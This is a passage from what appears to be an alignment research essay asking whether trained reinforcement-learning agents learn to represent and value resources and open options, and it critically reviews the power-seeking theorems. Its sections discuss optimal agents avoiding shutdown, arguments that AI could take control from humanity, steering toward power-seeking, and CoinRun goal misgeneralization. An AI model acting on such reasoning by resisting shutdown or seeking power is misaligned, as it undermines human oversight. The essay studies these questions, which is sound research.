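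The theorem is about agents that have already learned to predict the world, whereas a critic learns to predict only returns. Wentworth accepts that a learner's concerns affect which concepts it uses. In the discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he remarks that an alien who observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees, much like an alien who had never observed Earth. Another participant objects that concepts depend on tasks and tools even among people in the same environment. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars, and some Western anthropologists mistook it for an emergency refuge. Wentworth replies that values only select from a fixed and roughly discrete set of possible concepts. That may be enough for translating between minds, but learned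 value depends on which concepts the network actually forms, because a concept it never forms cannot gain value.

### Keys, routes and control

The number of keys an agent holds is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. Let X₁ be the screen now and X₂ the screen a few steps later. As long as the agent neither finds nor uses a key, either screen shows the count, so redundancy holds, and anything that fully accounts for the connection between the screens must determine the count. Given the count, where the agent found its keys doesn't affect what they will open. The network has very little to infer if the game displays the keys or a bank statement shows the balance. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a harder case, a variant of the video game Crafter that hides the inventory, so the agent has to remember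 what it is carrying.

In a maze that does not change, the number of open routes also meets the redundancy condition, since either screen shows the whole map. But the map itself accounts for the connection between the screens. An agent that stores the map has the information it needs to count the routes but may never count them. The theorem establishes that one quantity is a function of another, however hard that function is to compute. The function is trivial to compute for keys, but for routes the network has to work out where moves it has not made would lead.

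Control in general is harder still. Wentworth, in a reply under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, describes the information that matters at a distance as more a property of the universe than of the observer. Control, however, depends heavily on the agent. For example, a locked door hardly restricts an agent that has the key. A general measure of control also has to compare a choice of corridors with a bank balance by how well each would serve many different goals. The formal measure POWER does this by averaging over possible reward functions, but an agent trained on a single reward function never has to make that comparison.

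### Is a useful feature a learned feature?

In a discussion of experiments that measured POWER in gridworlds, one participant suggested that instrumental convergence might imply natural abstractions. If many agents find the same states useful, the abstractions worth having should mostly concern those states. For example, agents that benefit from being in the centre of an area would represent their distance from the centre and ignore the colour of the floor. The experimenter agreed, and suspected a link between POWER and how widely features in neural networks generalise. Wentworth endorsed much the same idea about his natural abstraction hypothesis.

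Agents that plan toward changing goals would plausibly represent resources and options, but not every network that predicts return would. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and one chest worth 1 in a fixed place, a junction three steps from the chest and a corridor three steps from it are both worth 0.729, so the number of exits doesn't help predict return. If the chest is instead equally likely to appear at any of four places, and the agent has to choose where to wait, a junction two steps from each place is worth 0.81, while a dead end two steps from one place and six from the others is worth 0.60.

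Distinguishing junctions from dead ends now helps the network, but it can do this without counting routes. It can memorise the good squares if the maze never changes, or check how many openings are next to the agent if it does. Training would favour computing something closer to "how much of the maze is within reach" only if these simpler cues left a substantial error.

### How probes work

Researchers usually look for such features with a probe, a simple model trained to read a concept out of a network's internal activity. They record the activity in many situations, label each situation with, say, the number of keys, fit the probe to some of the examples and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activity, so its success suggests that the network has already done most of the computing needed to work out the concept. A more flexible probe may detect concepts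 that a linear one misses, but it can also do some of that computing itself.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used probes to test whether reward teaches an agent a fact it would need for planning. The agent steers a small machine whose state it cannot see, using symbols that move the machine between states. The agent picks the symbol on about half of the steps, and the other symbols are random. It sees every symbol and receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. A recurrent network, which has a memory, could learn the machine's states when trained on them directly, but the same type of network often did not learn them from reward alone. For 106 of 153 randomly generated machines, a linear probe of the reward-trained network achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

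The network failed to learn the state most often on machines where no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. On these machines, it cannot work out the current state from recent symbols alone and has to keep track from the beginning. It failed on 86 of these 103 machines and on 20 of the other 50. The agents that failed to learn the state mostly played badly too, and only two of the 106 reached 85 percent of the best possible success rate. So a very useful feature can fail to form, but this is weak evidence that capable agents do without useful features.

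On a counter with five states, Allchin added a signal that showed the true state on only 10 percent of steps and noise on the rest, and the probe's margin over guessing rose from about 14 percentage points to 38. This suggests that a network is more likely to represent keys and money, which most environments show to the agent, than the number of routes, which few environments show.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls linear readouts largely descriptive, and *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reviews earlier findings that probes can recover properties a model does not need for its task. A probe can also succeed by picking up a clue from the input. Sion planned to test whether a language model represents the end of a path it has rejected, but found that in all 300 pilot problems the correct answer was the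 lowest reward printed in the prompt.

Testing whether the network uses the information a probe can read requires an intervention. Allchin changed the network's activity in the direction the probe associated with a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action appropriate to that state. On one task where the probe could read the state, the agent switched in 4 to 47 percent of cases across five training runs, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random changes of the same size. In two of the runs, the targeted change did no better than a random one. Agents that were also trained to predict the state switched more reliably, in 32 to 68 percent of cases.

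### What a Crafter agent makes of its inventory

The most direct evidence on resources comes from Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained an agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, plus small rewards for gaining health and small penalties for losing it. Naderi and colleagues edited one part of the critic's input, kept the rest the same and recorded how the value estimate changed, rather than using probes.

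One experiment took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped their inventories. In 89.1 percent of the episodes, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate of future reward at both moments, which is the opposite of what the argument about resources implies. This happens because each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory, so its inventory is a good record of which rewards it has already collected. The critic evidently responds to resources, but it has mainly learned to treat a well-stocked inventory as a sign that little reward remains.

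The critic also learned when certain tools matter. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined its first diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe, and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. The critic gave the highest value to having both in 95.6 percent of cases. In the same test with iron and a stone pickaxe, it did so in 87.7 percent of cases. Water in view usually raised the critic's estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. This dependence on context looks a lot like the "resource is usable here" feature that the K-task model needed to avoid overvaluing useless resources.

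The critic did not value survival unconditionally either. Dying carried no penalty, and in 69 percent of episodes the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Just beforehand, the critic's estimate was negative in 72 percent of these cases, and the agent was short of food, water or energy in nearly all of them. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour, and the agent then collected diamonds more often.

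All of these tests used a single training run, and the agent's input listed its inventory explicitly. Because Naderi and colleagues edited the input, their results cannot show whether the critic contains one internal feature for resources or a separate one for each item. Some of the edited situations, such as an early moment paired with an inventory from a later one, may be unlike anything the agent encountered in training.

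### Routes, walls and paths not taken

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids presented as text. They gave a probe the model's internal activity and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to predict what was in that square. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a non-linear probe was right 75.7 percent of the time and a linear one only 39.1 percent. The non-linear probe located the agent and the goal approximately, but was noticeably worse at finding walls. This is some evidence against the model representing its open options, because the walls determine which squares the agent can reach.

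The model's moves fitted the decoded maps fairly well. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. But when Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in single layers at the positions their probes had read, the model's behaviour did not change. It changed only when they intervened in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They could also decode some of the model's plans. Their best decoder got the next move right in 66 percent of episodes, but the next five moves in only 7 percent.

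An agent with open options has routes available besides the one it plans to take. Sion tested whether Gemma-4-31B, a language model, represents such alternatives. The model had to choose between two branches of a small network of states, and a probe had to identify a state two steps along the branch the model rejected. The probe got both members of a matched pair right 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a simple method that used only surface features of the text and the model's choice. However, the probe was unreliable, and later checks found that it could not consistently recover even some labels printed in the prompt. An improved version passed its control tests but scored 52.1 percent, which is not significantly different from the 50 percent expected by chance.

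In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), a model trained to predict the next token held 7.6 times as much information about a correct branch it did not take as about an unrelated decoy on a short task. On a longer task, the ratio fell to 1.45. So some models do represent alternatives, at least nearby ones. In reinforcement learning, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to read the planned moves and box pushes of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. None of these experiments tested whether a model represents the number of options open to it. Researchers have looked for a concept closer to that in AlphaZero, namely mobility in chess.

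### Steering toward power

Researchers can also try to change a language model's behaviour with a steering vector. To make one, they typically record the model's internal activity on pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and average the differences. Adding this average to the model's activity while it writes should make the behaviour more common.

*DISCO* (2025) uses 840 questions about power-seeking and 822 about wealth-seeking, each with one answer that favours the behaviour and one that rejects it. Vectors from such data capture how a model talks about wanting power, which may have little to do with whether it keeps track of how much power it has. In an example from *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a steered model responds warmly to a plan for ruling the world and offers ideas about economic policy. GPT-4 rated the reply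 8 out of 10 for power-seeking, though the model had no more control over anything than before.

A working steering vector also does not identify a unique feature. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For the same behaviour, different prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

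### Telling one general feature from several specific ones

Suppose a network has separate features for keys, fuel and rope. A probe trained on examples of all three could learn to add those features together, and would then seem to detect resources in general. But it would fail on a fourth resource, such as money. A fair test therefore has to train the probe on some kinds of resource and test it on others, preferably including open routes as well as things the agent can carry. The probe should also respond when the agent's abilities change but the scene does not, as when a locked door stops being an obstacle because the agent has found the key.

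*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a weak reason to expect features specific to each task. The paper describes a search for short summaries of an agent's history that would keep a language model agent as competent as before. Such summaries were often enough, but the information they needed differed between tasks. However, those agents did not need to compare resources across tasks, whereas an agent managing a budget for many projects would.

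Even a probe that passed the transfer test might have found only the network's estimate of return, since keys, fuel and open routes all tend to raise it. Ruling this out requires situations with equal returns but unequal options. With γ at 0.9, an agent in a dead end that will open its last chest one step from now has a return of 0.9. An agent at a junction that will open three chests, 9, 12 and 14 steps from now, has almost the same return. A general power feature should distinguish the two situations, and editing it should change the agent's choices about keys, fuel and routes alike, by more than a random edit of the same size would. Allchin's machines would be a convenient place to start, because their rules are fully known and a researcher could calculate exactly how many outcomes the agent can still bring about from each state.

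## Do learned value estimates favour open options as optimal ones do?

An agent could represent how many options it has without placing any value on that number. The best-known theorems imply that open options are valuable for most goals, but they concern agents that act optimally. A trained agent can only estimate the value of open options from its own imperfect behaviour, and its estimate can be lower or higher than the optimal value.

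### How POWER measures open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every situation, and V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of situation s under R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction in front converts the discounted sum into a reward per step.

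Suppose each situation's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one situation has a POWER of 0.5. An agent that can settle in either of two situations has a POWER of 0.67, because it can pick the better one. If it can settle in only one of them and must return there after each visit to the other, its POWER is 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

POWER averages over goals that an agent might have had, rather than using any actual agent's goals. A key can therefore raise POWER in a game where keys are useless, as long as it would help an agent earn reward under some other reward function.

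### Why most reward functions favour the larger set of options

An agent at a fork can go left to one room or right to a choice of two, and it stays for good in the room it enters. If a reward function gives 10 to the left room and 5 and 0 to the other two, going left is optimal. Swapping the 10 with either other reward makes going right optimal. Of the six ways to assign these three rewards to the rooms, four make going right optimal.

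Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that, after swapping the labels of some pairs of situations, everything the agent could do on the left matches something it could do on the right. They also assume that the agent can reach each side only by turning that way at the fork. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make right optimal as make left optimal. A similar result holds for which side has more POWER.

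An exact match is hard to find in an irregular world. The requirement is looser for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future: the match has to cover only the situations in which the agent could end up, and these must not overlap with the ones it could end up in by going elsewhere. Shutdown is usually a single situation with no exit, while an agent that keeps running can end up in many others. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to dodge the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

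"Most" here means a count of rearrangements, each with equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions this way.

The theorems also do not imply that an optimal agent collects POWER. An agent that stood at the fork forever would keep both sides open but never enter a room. An optimal agent gives up its options by using them. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one move leads to a POWER of 0.75 and another to 0.67, yet the second is optimal with probability two thirds. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions under which the agent gains a lot can raise it, whereas the probability of being optimal counts every reward function equally.

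### Junctions, dead ends and the planning horizon

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo calculated POWER on gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells. They gave each cell a random reward between 0 and 1, computed the optimal values, and averaged them over many draws. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner because it is at most two steps from any other cell, while a corner can be four steps from another cell. In a maze, junctions have the most POWER, dead ends the least, and corridors an amount in between.

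The discount factor changes which junctions have high POWER. With γ at 0.01, an agent effectively looks one step ahead, and all the junctions in the maze have about the same POWER. With γ at 0.99, high POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle. Harris and Suo compare two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent may need at least ten steps to reach the best cell from the first, but never needs more than seven from the second, so only a far-sighted agent has much reason to prefer the second. They found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

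Each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its own highest, so this concentration is only relative. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two situations, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 0.01 per step. A far-sighted agent in a maze where it can always turn back therefore has only a slight reason to prefer the centre. Large differences in POWER between neighbouring situations require choices that the agent can't quickly undo, such as using up its only key.

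### What a junction is worth to an imperfect agent

Harris and Suo's maps describe agents that always find the best route, whereas an on-policy critic averages what its own agent actually collects. Suppose a junction leads to n rooms, and at the start of each episode every room gets a new reward, independent of the others and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that sees the rewards before choosing takes the largest, which averages n/(n + 1). An agent that picks blindly averages 0.5 however many rooms there are. If the agent picks the best room with probability q and otherwise picks at random, it averages

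1/2 + q(n − 1)/(2(n + 1))

| Rooms | Blind choice (q = 0) | Partly skilled (q = 0.5) | Perfect choice (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Apart from discounting, a critic's estimate for the junction would settle at these values. Early in training, q is close to 0, so the critic learns to rate a junction with ten exits above one with three only as the agent gets better at choosing.

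The rewards also have to vary. If they are fixed, a junction is worth no more than a corridor to the best room, because a branch that the agent never takes adds nothing to on-policy value. Spare branches add value when the agent sometimes needs them. Suppose the best room is worth 1 and the next best 0.8, and the door to the best room is locked in one episode out of ten. The junction is worth 0.98 to an agent that then switches to the other room, and 0.9 to one that keeps trying the locked door.

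Extra branches can even lower the estimate. Agents in training usually take some actions at random to explore. Suppose one of three rooms holds a reward of 1 and the others are empty. An agent that picks a room at random in a tenth of its episodes, and otherwise goes to the rewarded one, averages about 0.93. If the rewarded room were the only one, the agent would average 1.

Turner and colleagues recognise the problem in an appendix, where they replace the optimal policy in POWER with the best policy that the agent knows. They compare the ordinary measure to saying that a person has the power to win the lottery because some choice of ticket would win. In their example, the agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the available actions lead to one final situation and half to another. On the right, there is an astronomically large number of actions. Two of them each lead to a different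 final situation, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform rewards and no discounting, a perfect agent has a POWER of 0.67 on the left and 0.75 on the right. A learner that never finds those two actions has 0.67 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so it has more POWER on the left.

### When learners overrate having a choice

Some learning methods err in the other direction. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the value of each action in each situation. It uses the temporal-difference update, but values the next situation at the estimate for its highest-rated action, which introduces a bias.

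Suppose a junction has four exits, each truly worth 0.5, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the four is too high by an average of 1.03s. With two exits the average excess is 0.56s, and with one it is zero. If s is 0.1, the agent on average values the four-way junction at 0.60, a two-way junction at 0.56 and a corridor with a single exit at 0.50, though all three are worth the same. The update then passes the discounted excess back to the situations that lead to the junction.

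This maximisation bias brings the agent close to valuing choice for its own sake. Four empty rooms produce the same overestimate as four good ones, so the agent could rate a junction above a corridor even after it has opened the last chest.

The bias shrinks as experience reduces the errors, and the agent speeds this up by trying whichever exit it overrates. The bias also nearly vanishes when one exit is better than the others by many times s. In a neural network, the estimates for different exits share weights, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. A correlation of 0.75 between these errors halves the bias. Designers can remove most of the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, choosing the action with one and reading its value from the other. The temporal-difference update for V(s) doesn't take a maximum, so critics that use it don't have this particular bias.

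### Extending the theorems to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function, is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if rearranging a setting that leads to A can make it lead to B. If every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two settings share any of them, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. An agent that tries five actions, learns their rewards and then repeats the best one is retargetable, while an agent that always takes the same action is not.

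Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and picks up keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early deep Q-learning system, did not explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for items could make it go elsewhere. But if an algorithm can explore three more rooms and stays in the first because keys earn more than swords, swapping the two rewards sends it out to fetch a sword. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

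The conclusion depends on what the settings reward. Suppose the agent has five possible first actions and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If the settings reward first actions, most settings lead to death, because the other four actions are fatal. If they reward later outcomes, most settings lead the agent down the ladder, because most outcomes require it to be alive.

Even in the second case, the result concerns the range of agents that a training process would produce under different rewards. It gives no reason to think that any one of them values having options, because each may just want something outside the first room.

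Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider a trained agent. They assume that its learned goal is a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. They then place the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and no action leads back to anything it saw in training.

Training does not constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If shutdown is optimal under one goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes the agent avoid shutdown. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 90 percent when n is 9. A state counts towards n if the agent can collect more than one visit's worth of discounted reward there. With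 a discount factor γ of 0.9, this includes every state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in.

Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions, which include a high discount factor and rewards that are never negative. The assumption about rewards matters in practice because the Crafter agent that walked into lava could lose reward by staying alive.

### Turner's criticism of his own results

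Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about trained agents, and has said he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking theorems. He thinks they encourage people to treat reward as a description of what an agent wants. He sees reward instead as a signal that strengthens some of the computations behind an agent's behaviour and weakens others. He has a higher opinion of the work on retargetability, which he thinks could apply to realistic training.

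Turner objects for a similar reason to Krakovna and Kramar's random pick from the reward functions that fit an agent's training. One network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Reward functions that fit this training can assign any rewards in new mazes, so very few of them favour either cheese or the top right corner there. But the trained network tended to go toward both, as Turner had predicted from its history of reinforcement. Brown and Young's agents also had preferences about unfamiliar objects that followed from their training.

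Krakovna replied that compatible goals can predict a tendency to seek power, even though they cannot predict an agent's behaviour in general, because so many of them lead to power-seeking. She also expected the kind of motives Turner describes to produce this tendency, since power often accompanies what training reinforces. Her first argument depends on the disputed assumption that an agent's goal is picked at random from the compatible ones. Her second avoids that assumption, but it is essentially the claim that agents learn to value power, and the theorem cannot be used as evidence for that.

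### What counts as an option?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems do not support the prediction that AI systems would take control away from humanity. Much of his case concerns that prediction. For instance, he objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers would do, and that they use simple reinforcement learning to model agents that are supposed to be brilliant. But two arguments in a later paper also affect the narrower question of whether an agent would value open options.

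In the first, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. If we accept this conclusion, designers could make agents harmless by building them a Dreamland. If we reply instead that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states no longer shows that agents avoid shutdown.

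The second reply is surely closer to the truth for a learned estimate. A network estimates a situation's value from its features, and a thousand ways of counting sheep would have nearly all their features in common. The formula n/(n + 1) holds only if the rewards are independent. If all n rooms always hold the same reward as one another, even a perfect chooser averages 0.5. If half of each room's reward is shared by all the rooms and the other half is independent, a perfect chooser with three rooms averages 0.63, compared with 0.75 when the rewards are fully independent. An agent should therefore learn to value exits that lead to different things much more than exits that lead to similar things.

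Thorstad also argues that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two acts would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one, and listing other crimes he might have committed does not make it more likely. To predict what an agent will value, we have to know how its values formed. This seems to me a valid objection to using the theorems as forecasts, though training itself might still favour power.

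### How much can be said without knowing the goal?

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a qualified defence. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything. He measures a situation by the set of lotteries it offers, meaning the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about.

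If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the agent's control in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney also proves weaker results for cases where one situation's lotteries include the other's only after outcomes are relabelled.

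Many pairs of situations do not fit any of these patterns, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict the choices of every such agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to one quarter, with the rest equally likely. If outcomes the agent likes are worth 1 and those it dislikes are worth 0, an agent that dislikes only one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first situation and 0.92 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.11 and 0.25. The first agent therefore prefers being able to prevent an outcome, while the second prefers being able to make one more likely, so no single ranking of the two situations predicts both choices.

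A critic would presumably depend on its training in the same way. It would learn to value ways of ruling outcomes out if training mainly punished rare disasters, and ways of making one outcome more likely if training mainly rewarded rare finds.

The differences shrink as the available power grows. Whatever its goal, an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as well off as it would be in any other situation, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a real chance of total control than about one facing many competitors, where seeking power requires sacrifices. He does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

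*The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper, leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost. The results also differ for a four-way junction in a maze where the agent has already opened every chest, a case that matters to the argument about learned value.

| Measure or result | What it concerns | The junction in the emptied maze |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | A perfect agent that wants only chests | Worth 0 |
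| POWER | Perfect agents, averaged over many possible goals | Worth more than a dead end, because other goals would use the exits |
| The theorems on retargeting, compatible goals and random utilities | The choices that most settings or goals favour | No value for any particular agent |
| On-policy estimate | What one agent has learned to expect from its own behaviour | 0 after enough visits; before that, whatever carries over from full mazes |
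| Q-learning estimate | What one agent has learned, using its highest-rated action | As above, plus up to 1.03s until the errors shrink |

Only the last two rows describe something an agent acquires through training. In both, as in the K-task model, the unwarranted value disappears once the agent has seen enough empty mazes.

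## Does an agent pursue whatever its value estimate rates highly?

Suppose an agent is in a room with a key, and there are no chests left anywhere. The agent values the situation after picking up the key at 0.8, although its true value is 0. It correctly values the situation after leaving the key at 0. Whether the error makes the agent pick up the key depends on how value estimates affect its choice of actions, which varies a good deal between learning methods.

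### Agents that choose by their estimates

A Q-learning agent acts on the error directly. Apart from occasional random exploration, it follows the rule

π(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in situation s. With γ at 0.9, taking the key scores 0.72 and leaving it scores 0, so the agent takes it. Only the ranking matters. An error of 0.001 would have the same effect here, and Kang notes in lecture slides that an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can switch such an agent to a different action. An error that raised both estimates equally would change nothing.

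The size of the error matters when fetching the key delays the reward. Suppose the agent could open the last chest now for a reward of 1, or fetch a spare key first and open the chest one step later. If it overrates the spare key by e, its value estimate for the detour is 0.9 × (1 + e), which exceeds 1 when e is more than 0.11.

Agents that plan ahead with a value network, as many chess and Go programs do, also act on the network's errors. An agent that looks k steps ahead picks the path with the highest sum of foreseen rewards plus γ^k V(s_k), where s_k is the path's final situation. Looking further ahead reduces the weight on the estimate, to 0.35 after ten steps if γ = 0.9, and a search that reaches the end of the game does not need the estimate. But a search also picks the highest-scoring of many final situations, so it has a maximisation bias like Q-learning's.

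### Agents that learn a policy

In policy-gradient methods, the actor gives each action a probability, π(a|s), and training changes these probabilities directly. The update for each action is proportional to Â ∇log π(a|s), where Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. The critic's value estimates affect the actor only through Â.

The safest way to use a critic is as a baseline, which means setting Â to the actual return minus V(s). A wrong V(s) then has no effect on average, because it is the same for every action. Poupart (2018) gives the proof in one line:

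Σ_a ∇π(a|s) V(s) = V(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0

For example, suppose the critic values the empty room itself at 0.8, and the agent takes the key 90 percent of the time. Both actions return 0, so both have an advantage of −0.8. Each time the agent takes the key, the update lowers its preference for taking it by 0.08 (times the learning rate), and each time it leaves the key, the update raises that preference by 0.72. The agent takes the key nine times as often as it leaves it, so these changes cancel on average, and the critic's error adds noise without pushing the agent toward either action.

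The critic can mislead the actor when training bootstraps, which means using the estimate for the next situation in place of the rewards that actually follow. The advantage is then the temporal-difference error:

Â = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The advantage of taking the useless key is now 0.72 higher than that of leaving it, so training makes the agent more likely to take it. Sutton and Barto, whose textbook the slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote, call a value function a "critic" only when it is used for bootstrapping, because only that use introduces bias.

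Most systems fall between these two methods. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a setting λ that mixes them. At λ = 0 the advantage is the one-step formula above, and at λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the bias from bootstrapping on a simulated running robot. They used about two million runs to estimate the direction an ideal update would move the actor. At every checkpoint they examined, the average update with bootstrapping pointed further from this direction than the average update without a critic, and updates with the heaviest bootstrapping became worse as training went on. Larger batches of experience reduce noise but cannot remove this bias.

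Critic errors therefore affect the actor only during training, because a trained actor chooses actions without using the critic. This matters for the K-task model, in which the estimates are correct in every training task and go wrong only in new ones. If the actor never trains in a new task, those errors never affect it. If it does train there, they push it toward useless keys only until the critic corrects its estimate. So for actor-critic agents, a critic that overrates a resource in an unfamiliar setting does not by itself explain hoarding, because the actor itself would have to overgeneralise.

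### Paying for a score and paying for its change

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent, which is called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach it the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for riding toward a goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

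Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the discounted change in the score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these payments, all the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation. The agent cannot change that term, so the behaviour that was optimal before is still optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is sure to leave optimal behaviour unchanged.

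Suppose holding a key adds 0.5 to the score and γ is 0.9. Picking up a key gives a reward of 0.45, and every later step of holding it gives 0.45 − 0.5, or −0.05. Over an unlimited future, these discounted losses add up to 0.45, which cancels the initial reward. If the designer instead used the score itself as the reward, giving 0.5 on every step, an agent could collect a return of 5 by holding one key forever. It would never use the key to open a chest worth 1. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful work in robotics has nevertheless used direct rewards of this kind.

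A critic's estimate works like a potential. Schulman and colleagues show that the temporal-difference error is the original reward plus a shaping payment with Φ = V. The useless key valued at 0.8 therefore gives the actor's update a bonus of 0.72 at pickup, followed by a loss of 0.08 on each later step. With λ at 1, the losses cancel the bonus. A lower λ gives later steps less weight, so part of the bonus remains. If the agent keeps the key indefinitely, the fraction of the error that gets through is

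γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)

With λ at 0.95, this is 31 percent when γ is 0.9 and 98 percent when γ is 0.999. A far-sighted agent, meaning one with a high γ, recovers the bonus so slowly that the losses have little effect.

Results on shaping also apply to an agent that brings an inflated value estimate into a new task. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. An agent that already overrates keys therefore learns like a beginner given misleading shaping rewards. It may waste time on keys at first, but its optimal behaviour is unchanged.

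### The critic and the actor in CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

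Langosco and colleagues then recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently associated high value with the end wall.

If the actor shared this goal, it should have stopped at the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, still moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through.

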